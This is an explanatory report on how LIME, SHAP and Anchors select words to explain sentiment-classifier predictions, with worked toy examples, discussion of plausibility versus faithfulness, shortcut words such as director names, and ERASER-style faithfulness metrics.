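# Plausibility and faithfulness in sentiment explanations: LIME, SHAP and Anchors compared

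## What makes an explanation of a sentiment prediction good?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic sorting of texts by the opinion they express. Its basic tool is the sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text as positive or negative. Companies use these models on product reviews and customer feedback. Researchers often build and test them on film reviews, which usually come with a rating that shows whether the text should count as positive or negative. A developer gathers thousands of labelled reviews, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the outputs mostly match the labels. The model can then label reviews that were not in the training data. It usually also outputs a probability, such as 0.93 for positive.

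Some classifiers are easy to read. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, start from one of these, a logistic regression on word counts. It holds one coefficient for every word in its vocabulary. To label a review, it multiplies each word's count by that word's coefficient, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

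$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle x, \theta \rangle}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of word counts and $\theta$ is the list of coefficients. If "masterpiece" has a large positive coefficient, each occurrence raises the sum by the same amount in every review, and anyone can look that amount up.

A neural classifier turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through successive layers that mix them, so what "moving" adds to the output depends on the words around it. All the parameters can be inspected, but none of them is the weight of "moving". People call such a model a black box because they can see the text go in and the label come out but can't follow what happens in between. Other kinds of model can be black boxes too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a random forest (a vote among 1,000 decision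 trees) on averaged word vectors and considered it impossible to interpret without a technique like theirs.

### An explanation made of words

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as showing people text or pictures that help them understand how the parts of the input relate to the output. For a sentiment prediction, the obvious parts are the words, so an explanation is the set of words, with or without weights, that a method identifies as the reason for one prediction. It might be "moving" alone, or "moving" with a weight of 0.4 and "long" with a weight of −0.1, where the minus sign marks evidence against the label.

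LIME, SHAP and Anchors produce explanations of this kind post hoc, meaning after training and without changing the classifier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), calls them highlight explanations and notes that post-hoc techniques suit a broad range of models because nobody has to modify or retrain anything. The three methods also treat the classifier as a black box, using only its output on altered versions of the text. Other post-hoc methods need access to the model's internals. *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of methods that compute gradients (how much the output shifts when the numbers representing a word shift slightly), which only work if the model is differentiable.

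An explanation method that treats the model as a black box works on decision trees, neural networks and future models alike, so a developer can compare explanations of rival models side by side. However, the explanation may not fully match the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model, which would be impractical to read. They settle for an explanation that matches how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of one text. Such an explanation may not hold for the whole collection, because a word can matter a great deal in one review and hardly at all across the collection, or the other way round.

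### The words that people mark

People can also give reasons for a label. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in film reviews that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it if the review was negative. They gave the annotators examples such as "The romance was enchanting". The words annotators mark as evidence for a text's sentiment are the human rationale for it.

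Zaidan and colleagues originally intended the markings, or rationales, to teach a classifier why a review was positive as well as that it was. With the largest training set, adding the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Only later did researchers use them to judge explanations.

Human annotations are a somewhat inexact standard. When four people marked the same reviews for Zaidan and colleagues, the most thorough averaged 11.36 passages per review and the least thorough averaged 5.02. They mostly marked the same places. At least one other annotator had marked something that overlapped with 91.4% of the least thorough annotator's passages and 75.5% of the most thorough annotator's. But Zaidan and colleagues had told them not to go out of their way to mark everything, so a missing mark doesn't mean that the annotator thought the word irrelevant. DeYoung and colleagues later had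 annotators go back over a fifth of these reviews and mark all the evidence.

Many papers use "rationale" both for the words that people mark and for the words that a model or method selects. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to this, partly because the word suggests human intent behind a machine's selection. In this report, human rationales come only from people, and LIME, SHAP and Anchors produce explanations.

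### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged against what people think or against what the classifier did. The standard statement of this difference is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a sentiment classifier, that process comes down to what it used to reach its prediction.

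The terms plausibility and faithfulness were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg objected that authors kept confusing them, or measured one without saying which. Their examples of papers that confuse the two include Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP. They want researchers to evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately, and they reject human agreement as evidence of faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of models much larger than sentiment classifiers, still sorts the evaluation of explanations under these two headings. Sun keeps both and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user achieve a concrete goal.

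In practice, researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with human rationales, the words people marked as supporting the label. This takes little work once the markings exist, but it is an indirect measure, because an explanation could convince a reader without matching anyone's markings. DeYoung and colleagues caution that agreement with human rationales doesn't establish that the model relied on those words. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning process directly, so researchers have to change the text and infer from the output which words mattered.

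Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation of a few words approximates a long computation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and complain that researchers keep proving, with counterexamples, that some method isn't strictly faithful. They would rather know when a method is faithful enough to use. For example, a method might fail on a question-answering task and still be faithful for the sentiment of film reviews.

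A toy case illustrates the two terms. The text is "brilliant and moving". The classifier's only rule is to output positive if the text contains "brilliant", "moving" or both, and negative otherwise. The annotators mark both words, so the human rationale is {brilliant, moving}. No real classifier is this simple, but because this rule is the toy classifier's whole reasoning process, anyone can check an explanation against it.

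### When the director's name decides

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Spielberg's latest is long but moving" positive because of the name "Spielberg", and would have done so whatever the reviewer thought of the film. Annotators mark "moving" as the evidence for the label. Nearly everyone would be satisfied with an explanation that lists "moving", although it would be wrong about the classifier. An explanation that lists "Spielberg" is faithful, but people will find it odd.

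A sentiment classifier can learn to rely on a person's name. Wang and Culotta fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest coefficients. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" pushed the prediction towards positive, as expected, but so did "spielberg". The name of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative coefficient than "failure". Many of Spielberg's films get good reviews, so his name appears mostly in positive ones. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but people would not accept it as a reason.

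To tell shortcuts from genuine evidence, Wang and Culotta searched the data for sentences with nearly the same context but a different word in place of the one being tested. The positive sentence "it's refreshing to see a movie that" closely matches "it's rare to see a movie that", which is negative. The label changes with the word, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine evidence. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin", and both are positive, which suggests that "spielberg" is a shortcut. Such matches aren't always available or close, so Wang and Culotta used them as inputs to a second classifier, trained on words that people had sorted by hand.

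The problem can easily go unnoticed if we look only at accuracy. If the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, Spielberg's name predicts praise in both, so relying on it doesn't lower accuracy until reviewers dislike one of his films.

The suspect words don't have to be names either. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that in a standard collection of IMDB film reviews, the presence of "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. This case is harder to judge, because annotators would often be right to mark "love" too. The word becomes a shortcut when the classifier relies on it in a review that complains about a tedious love story.

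Neural classifiers also learn shortcuts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative, then trained RoBERTa, a neural language model, on the remaining reviews. Before this training, the words whose vectors lay closest to "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while those closest to "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable". An explanation of a negative prediction that listed "movie" would look absurd to a reader but could well be correct for this classifier. Real data rarely contains such a perfect correlation, but Chew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for weaker ones.

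### Who needs which

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation. If the classifier relies on directors' names, an explanation that lists "moving" hides the fault. In an example from outside sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right, where guessing would get about half. Retraining it on data without many of these cues raised that to 69.0%, so the explanation seems to have exposed a real fault. It was useful because it was implausible, listing words that no annotator would have marked as reasons.

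Other readers have to decide whether to trust a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. She compares the list with what she knows about flu and accepts or rejects the prediction. A reader of sentiment labels can do the same, and if the explanation lists only punctuation marks and "the", something is probably wrong. This comparison tests plausibility, but it only helps the reader judge the prediction if the listed words contributed to it. She therefore also needs the explanation to be faithful, which she can't check by reading it.

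Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but doesn't reflect that reasoning, this may be the worst case. Their paper on social attribution raises the same worry with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model labels it negative because of "Iran" (with "Hawaii" instead, the label would be positive), but the part of the system that selects words for display, trained to imitate human rationales, shows "disappointed". A reader would think the model had overreacted to one gloomy word and would never learn about the prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that building systems to be plausible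 is an ethical problem in itself, because the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. Most of the field takes a weaker position, and plausibility is still worth measuring, but a high plausibility score can't make up for a low faithfulness score.

Even with decent classifiers, the method that best finds the words behind a prediction can differ from the one that best finds the words people mark. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) compared the three methods in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*. When they gave eight sentiment classifiers only the words each method had selected, the classifiers were most accurate on LIME's words. When they compared the selected words with human rationales, Anchors agreed best.

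## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchors choose their words?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all make perturbed copies of the text, with some words deleted, masked or replaced, and record the classifier's output for each copy. For example, if each word in "brilliant and moving" can be either kept or removed, there are eight possible copies, including the intact text and the empty one. The methods differ in which copies they use and what they compute from the outputs, so they can pick different words from the same text and classifier.

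### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Even a complicated classifier may behave almost linearly on texts close to the one being explained, much as a short stretch of a curve looks nearly straight. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of that text. The model has one weight per word, and these weights are the explanation.

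LIME first represents the text as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each distinct word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. It then makes copies of the text, deleting a random number of randomly chosen words from each. It runs the classifier on each copy and stores the probability of the class being explained. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

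A copy that has lost nearly all its words says little about how the classifier treats the original, so LIME weights each copy by its closeness:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance between the original $x$ and the copy $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance. When $x$ and $z$ are lists of ones and zeros, this distance is one minus the square root of the share of words that remain, so a copy of "brilliant and moving" is 0.18 away from the original after one deletion and 0.42 away after two.

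LIME then looks for the linear model $g$ with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on the copy, $z'$ is that copy written as ones and zeros, and $w_j$ is the weight of word $j$. The user also chooses $K$, the maximum number of words with nonzero weights. Trying every possible set of $K$ words would take far too long, so LIME first selects $K$ words with the Lasso (a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to exactly zero) and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

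The toy classifier from the previous section outputs 1 (positive) if the text contains "brilliant", "moving" or both, and 0 (negative) otherwise. If we use each of the eight copies once and, for simplicity, count them equally, a word's weight is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. All four copies that contain "brilliant" are positive, so their average is 1. Of the four that lack it, two contain "moving", so their average is 0.5. "Brilliant" therefore gets a weight of 0.5, and so does "moving". "And" gets 0, because the average is 0.75 with or without it.

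The intercept $w_0$ is 0.25, so the linear model outputs 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full text, while the classifier outputs 1. It is off by 0.25 on every other copy too, since no linear model can reproduce an "or". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing that figure to the user. Some behaviour also cannot be explained by any list of present and absent parts. Their example is an image classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no patch of the picture can explain. A sentiment classifier that reacts to word order would pose the same problem, because deleting words never rearranges them.

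### SHAP

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input (here, words) as the players and the model's output as the winnings. To score one word, take some set of the other words, find the output for that set, add the word and see how far the output moves. The word's Shapley value is a weighted average of these movements over all possible sets:

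$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all words in the text, $S$ is a subset of $F$ that leaves out word $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$ if we add the words one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, over all possible orders.

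For the toy text, whichever of "brilliant" and "moving" is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other does not change it. Each comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each word 0.5 and gives "and" 0. LIME gave the same weights when the copies were weighted equally.

A classifier expects a whole text, so $f(S)$ needs a definition for when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given only the words in $S$. Because this expectation is hard to compute, they simplify it by assuming that the features are independent, and sometimes also that the model is linear. For text, software usually deletes or masks the missing words, which can produce copies as unnatural as LIME's.

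The number of sets is the other obstacle. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 of them, and each extra word doubles the number. Lundberg and Lee's main answer for black-box models is Kernel SHAP, which rests on a theorem connecting Shapley values to LIME. If one drops the limit on the number of words and replaces LIME's closeness weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

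where $M$ is the number of words in the text and $|z'|$ the number that remain in the copy, then LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values. In practice Kernel SHAP runs this regression on a sample of the copies, so its results are estimates.

In a ten-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy with one or nine words left, and about 0.0014 to a copy with five. LIME would give the one-word copy a low weight because it is far from the original. Kernel SHAP weights it as heavily as the nine-word copy because one shows what a word does alone and the other shows what a word adds to a nearly complete text. The formula gives the empty and the intact text infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. In Lundberg and Lee's trials on two decision trees, Kernel SHAP needed fewer calls to the model than older sampling methods to reach accurate estimates,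 and LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

The SHAP software library also has a Partition explainer, which makes fewer calls to the classifier by grouping the words. It arranges neighbouring words in a tree and divides the credit between the largest branches, then divides each branch's share among its smaller branches, down to single words. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that Guillermo Owen devised for players in fixed groups. The grouping can change the scores. Suppose any one of "brilliant", "moving" and "funny" is enough for a positive label and all three are present. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree puts "brilliant" and "moving" on one branch and "funny" on the other, each branch gets 1/2, so "funny" gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, although the classifier treats all three words alike. Papers that report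 "SHAP" results for text may have used either version.

Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP rests on three guarantees:

- Local accuracy: the scores of all the words, added to the output for the empty text, equal the output for the full text. In the toy case 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, whereas LIME's linear model gave 1.25.
- Missingness: a word that isn't in the text gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score can't fall.

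Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other additive method must violate local accuracy or consistency. This is slightly wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), constructs a different scoring method that has all three. It removes the words in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in output it causes. On "brilliant and moving", removing "brilliant" and then "and" changes nothing, but then removing "moving" takes the output from 1 to 0. "Moving" gets all the credit only because it came last. To exclude such methods, we need a fourth property, symmetry, which requires equal scores for words that contribute equally. Lundberg and Lee had considered symmetry and called it redundant. Shapley values do satisfy it, so users of SHAP aren't affected, but the three original properties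 don't rule out every other additive method. Van Batenburg also shows that the formula printed with the uniqueness theorem can violate local accuracy; the formula given above doesn't have this fault.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, soon became dissatisfied with linear explanations. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they objected that the weights come with no indication of where they apply. Even if the weights describe the classifier well around one text, a reader can't tell how different another text can be before they stop applying. In *Anchors* (2018), they illustrate this with a neural sentiment classifier and two sentences. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumed that "not" was also positive in a sentence containing "not good" would get the prediction wrong.

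Anchors replaces the weights with a rule. The anchor for the first sentence is {not, bad}, meaning that while both words are present, the classifier almost always predicts positive. For a text without one of them the rule makes no claim. How reliable such a rule is depends on its precision, the share of perturbed copies containing the anchor $A$ that get the same label as the original:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z|A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

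$\mathcal{D}(z|A)$ is the distribution of copies in which the anchor's words stay fixed, and the bold 1 is 1 for a copy with the same label and 0 otherwise. Here $f$ is the label, so a fall in the probability from 0.99 to 0.51 makes no difference as long as the label stays positive.

High precision alone is easy to get. The whole text is a perfectly precise anchor for itself, and a useless one. Anchors therefore wants the rule with the largest coverage, meaning the probability that the rule applies to a copy when nothing is fixed, among the rules that are precise enough:

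$$\max_{A}\ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95. The $\delta$ is needed because the algorithm can only estimate precision from a sample. Shorter rules usually apply to more texts, so in practice the algorithm looks for a short rule.

Anchors starts with an empty rule, which applies to every text. In each round it adds each remaining word to the rule in turn to form a set of candidates, and keeps the one with the highest estimated precision. It stops when the rule's precision exceeds the threshold with high confidence. Testing every candidate thoroughly would take too many calls to the classifier, so Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Each candidate rule is a machine,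 and each altered copy of the text given to the classifier is a pull. The algorithm keeps testing the leading candidate and its most promising alternative until the leader is clearly better or the difference is too small to matter. Keeping only one candidate per round can still end with a poor rule, so implementations often keep several (a beam search).

In the 2018 paper, the words outside the anchor are replaced with random words of the same part of speech, preferably similar in meaning, so that the copies remain coherent sentences of the same length. Software often uses a cruder method. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out that the inventors' own code by default gives each word outside the anchor a one-half probability of being replaced with the token "UNK" (for "unknown"), and that the resulting nonsense can fool a classifier. Alibi, a software library for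 explanations, offers a choice between "UNK", similar words and words that a language model considers likely in that place, according to its documentation page *Anchors*. A rule that is precise under one of these settings may not be precise under another, so an anchor's meaning depends partly on the setting.

With the "UNK" setting, the toy example takes one round. The empty rule has a precision of 0.75, because a copy turns negative only if both "brilliant" and "moving" disappear, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding "and" leaves the precision at 0.75, while adding either "brilliant" or "moving" raises it to 1. Anchors returns {brilliant} or {moving}, depending on chance. Either rule is correct, but someone who reads {brilliant} doesn't learn that "moving" would also have been enough.

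### When the classifier needs both words

A classifier might label the text "not bad" positive only if both words are present. Of the four copies made by keeping or removing each word, only the intact one is positive. With equal weighting, LIME compares an average output of 0.5 with "not" against 0 without it, so "not" gets 0.5, and "bad" gets the same. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because adding whichever word comes second changes the output from 0 to 1. "Brilliant" and "moving" received the same numbers from a classifier that needed only one of them, so these numbers don't show whether a classifier needs both words or just one.

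Anchors starts with the empty rule, which has a precision of 0.25. Adding "not" or "bad" alone raises it only to 0.5, so the search has to continue to {not, bad}, which has a precision of 1.

Equal weighting is a simplification. LIME usually gives more weight to copies close to the original text, which makes the scores differ between the two cases. If every deletion halved a copy's weight, "brilliant" and "moving" would get 1/3 each, while "not" and "bad" would get 2/3 each. This is because, close to the original text, losing one of two sufficient words rarely matters, whereas losing one of two necessary words usually does. But a user who sees only one case, as two bars of equal length on a chart, would have trouble telling which kind of classifier produced them. The intercept also differs (0.25 for "or" and −0.25 for "and" with equal weighting), but it isn't attached to any word.

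### Classifiers with known answers

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors 100 times each on hand-written sentiment rules. Like the toy classifier, these rules are simple enough for anyone to know the right answer. When the rule was just "positive if the text contains 'good'", both methods singled out "good".

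LIME and Anchors gave different explanations for a classifier that labels a text positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". On a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the largest weight and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal ones. Anchors returned only "good". The later paper with Precioso proves that an idealised version of Anchors, which checks every possible rule, must do this because {good} is the shortest rule that guarantees the label. The anchor is therefore the same as for a classifier that looks only for "good", so this time the anchor omits the influence of "not" and "bad", which LIME's weights show.

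The table sets out the explanations for these small classifiers, worked out by hand with all of LIME's copies weighted equally.

| Positive if the text contains | LIME weights | Shapley values | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" or "moving" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | one of the two |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | {not, bad} |
| "not" and "bad", or "good" | not 1/4, bad 1/4, good 3/4 | not 1/6, bad 1/6, good 2/3 | {good} |

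In the last row, LIME and SHAP also give the words different weights from each other, though they rank them in the same order. The agreement in the first two rows depends on only two words mattering.

Repeating a word can make Anchors leave it out. Suppose the classifier outputs positive if a review contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly {very, good}. Lopardo and colleagues then repeated "very". With four occurrences the anchor usually still contained both words, but with five it was usually just {good}. This happens because Anchors treats each occurrence as a separate word and replaces it with probability one half. If only "good" stays fixed, the label changes only when every "very" is replaced. With four occurrences the chance of that is 1 in 16, so {good} has a precision of 0.9375, just under the threshold of 0.95. With five the chance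 is 1 in 32, so the precision rises to 0.969 and {good} passes. This doesn't happen with LIME, which deletes all occurrences of a word at once. Lopardo and Garreau cite an earlier proof by Mardaoui and Garreau that, for rules of this kind, LIME gives every required word the same weight however often it occurs.

The anchor {good} is correct by Anchors' own definition, because random copies of this review that keep "good" almost always stay positive. The rule can mislead when it is applied to other reviews. Alibi's explanation of the anchor {not, good} is that the sentiment stays negative whatever the other words in the review are, and most readers would probably understand any anchor that way. But this classifier would call a new review with "good" and without "very" negative, even though the review satisfies the rule {good}.

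Lopardo and colleagues also examined linear classifiers, including logistic regressions like those in the previous section, but with TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. Using an approximation to the precision, they proved that, under mild conditions, the idealised Anchors adds words in descending order of coefficient multiplied by rarity weight until the rule is precise enough, and never adds words that count against the label. This is reassuring, as they say, but the actual software follows the order only loosely.

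They trained logistic regressions on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB film reviews and compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the classifier's own list. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.69 for the restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. On reviews where the classifier gave its prediction a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

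Lopardo and colleagues attribute the gap to how easy most predictions are. When the classifier is confident about a review, many words have to be removed to change the label, so many different short rules reach 95% precision and the software picks among them more or less at random. According to Alibi, the anchor can even be empty if no word has to be kept to preserve the label, which is typical of datasets in which one label dominates, while a very long anchor may indicate a text close to the boundary between the labels. Lopardo and colleagues found similar results with neural networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, where they ranked the words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's value, again with the rarity weighting. The overlap with the anchors ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across all reviews and was mostly higher where the classifier was unsure.

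In the 2022 comparison, which used a slightly different list of top words, Anchors scored 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22 on the same three collections. LIME scored higher and was faster, while Anchors took an average of 34 seconds per IMDB review. Lopardo and Garreau conclude that LIME is better at detecting the most important words. That conclusion is fair, but LIME is designed to rank words by importance. As they note, an anchor is a smallest sufficient set of words, which need not be the ones with the largest weights.

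### A ranking, a division and a guarantee

The three methods give different kinds of explanation. LIME ranks words by influence. A weight of 0.4 on "moving" means that, among copies close to this text, those with the word have a predicted probability about 0.4 higher, other words being equal. SHAP divides the score fairly among the words, so their values add up to the difference between the output for the actual text and the output for the empty text. An anchor is a sufficient condition, a set of words that nearly always keeps the label the same as long as the other words change only in the ways the software changes them.

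LIME and SHAP explanations look much alike to readers, as Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) observe in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. Both methods produce scores that software can display as coloured words or bars, and both can include evidence against the label. When Lopardo and Garreau gave a logistic classifier coefficients of +5 for "good" and −1 for "love", LIME assigned weights to both words, while Anchors listed only "good". The words within an anchor also have no order, so when Schoenegger and colleagues deleted words from most to least important, they had to delete the anchor's words in random order.

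The three methods also set the length of an explanation differently. A LIME user chooses $K$. SHAP scores every word, so its user has to decide where to cut the list. Anchors stops when the rule reaches the threshold, which may take one word or ten. A study that compares the selected words therefore partly compares these stopping points. On "brilliant and moving", LIME or SHAP cut off at two words would return exactly what the annotators marked, while Anchors would return only one of those words. El Zini and colleagues nevertheless found Anchors ahead on agreement with human rationales, which would be unlikely if real reviews worked like this example.

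## How can one test whether the chosen words drove the prediction?

In the removal test, researchers delete or mask the explanation's words and measure how much the output changes. If "moving" drove a positive prediction, the output should become less positive without it. In the keep-only test, researchers delete everything else and check whether the prediction stays the same. The classifier should still lean positive when little besides "moving" remains.

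Researchers score both tests by accuracy or by probability. To score by accuracy, they run the classifier on a collection of altered texts and count how many labels it still gets right. El Zini and colleagues did this with the keep-only test in their 2022 comparison. Accuracy is easy to understand but coarse, because it changes only when a label changes.

Accuracy compares the output with the true label, but an explanation should account for the classifier's own prediction, right or wrong. Suppose a classifier mislabels a bad review as positive because of the word "Spielberg". A faithful explanation lists "Spielberg", and the classifier repeats its mistake when given that word alone. A list of words that led the classifier to the correct label would score higher on accuracy but be less faithful.

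### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual probability scores come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the set of words in the explanation, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, the class it predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls in the removal test, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls in the keep-only test, and lower is better. A sufficiency of 0 means that the explanation's words alone give the same probability as the full text.

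Suppose a classifier gives "Spielberg's latest is long but moving" a probability of 0.93 for positive. The probability is 0.45 without "Spielberg's" and 0.88 with that word alone, so the explanation {Spielberg's} has a comprehensiveness of 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0.05. If the probability is 0.91 without "moving" and 0.60 with "moving" alone, the explanation {moving} has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.33, which is worse on both measures.

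DeYoung and colleagues suggest turning weights such as LIME's into a set of words by taking as many top-ranked words as annotators marked on average in that dataset. They also propose averaging the score over several cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This evaluates the whole ranking and depends less on one arbitrary cut-off.

Papers calculate sufficiency in different ways. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the difference, so that higher is better, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Anyone comparing sufficiency scores across papers has to check first whether higher or lower is better.

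### Why random words are needed for comparison

A comprehensiveness of 0.19 means little by itself, because deleting almost any words from a review changes the output somewhat. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings of the words. On film reviews, with a classifier built on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random words. Sufficiency was 0.093 for LIME and 0.330 for random words. LIME's words clearly mattered more to this classifier than random ones.

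Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison into the score itself. They run a keep-only test and compute the share of the prediction that survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

One test keeps only the chosen words and calculates how much of the model's rise in probability over an empty text remains. It repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of words, and the win rate is the percentage of these sets that keep a smaller share than the chosen words. For example, suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the share kept is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If this is higher than the share for 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is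 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

An explanation can have a high raw score but a poor win rate. In a side experiment, Basu and Chakraborty deleted whole steps from the written reasoning of a large Llama model on a sentiment task. The raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but deleting the chosen steps had a larger effect than deleting random ones only 20% of the time. The raw score was high because removing almost any steps would have disrupted the output.

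They also tested LIME on BERT with SST-2, a collection of short passages from film reviews. LIME's words kept 0.617 of the prediction, the most of the four methods tested, but their advantage over random words was statistically significant in only 11.4% of cases. Any method would probably struggle to beat random words by a significant margin on short texts. A ten-word sentence contains only 45 pairs of words, so random draws will often hit the best pair or one nearly as good.

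### Scoring the toy explanations

The toy classifiers from the previous sections output either 0 or 1, so we can work out their scores by hand. The first three rows use the text "brilliant and moving", and the last two use "not bad".

| Positive if the text contains | Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" or "moving" | {brilliant} | 0 | 0 |
| "brilliant" or "moving" | {brilliant, moving} | 1 | 0 |
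| "brilliant" or "moving" | {and} | 0 | 1 |
| "not" and "bad" | {not} | 1 | 1 |
| "not" and "bad" | {not, bad} | 1 | 0 |

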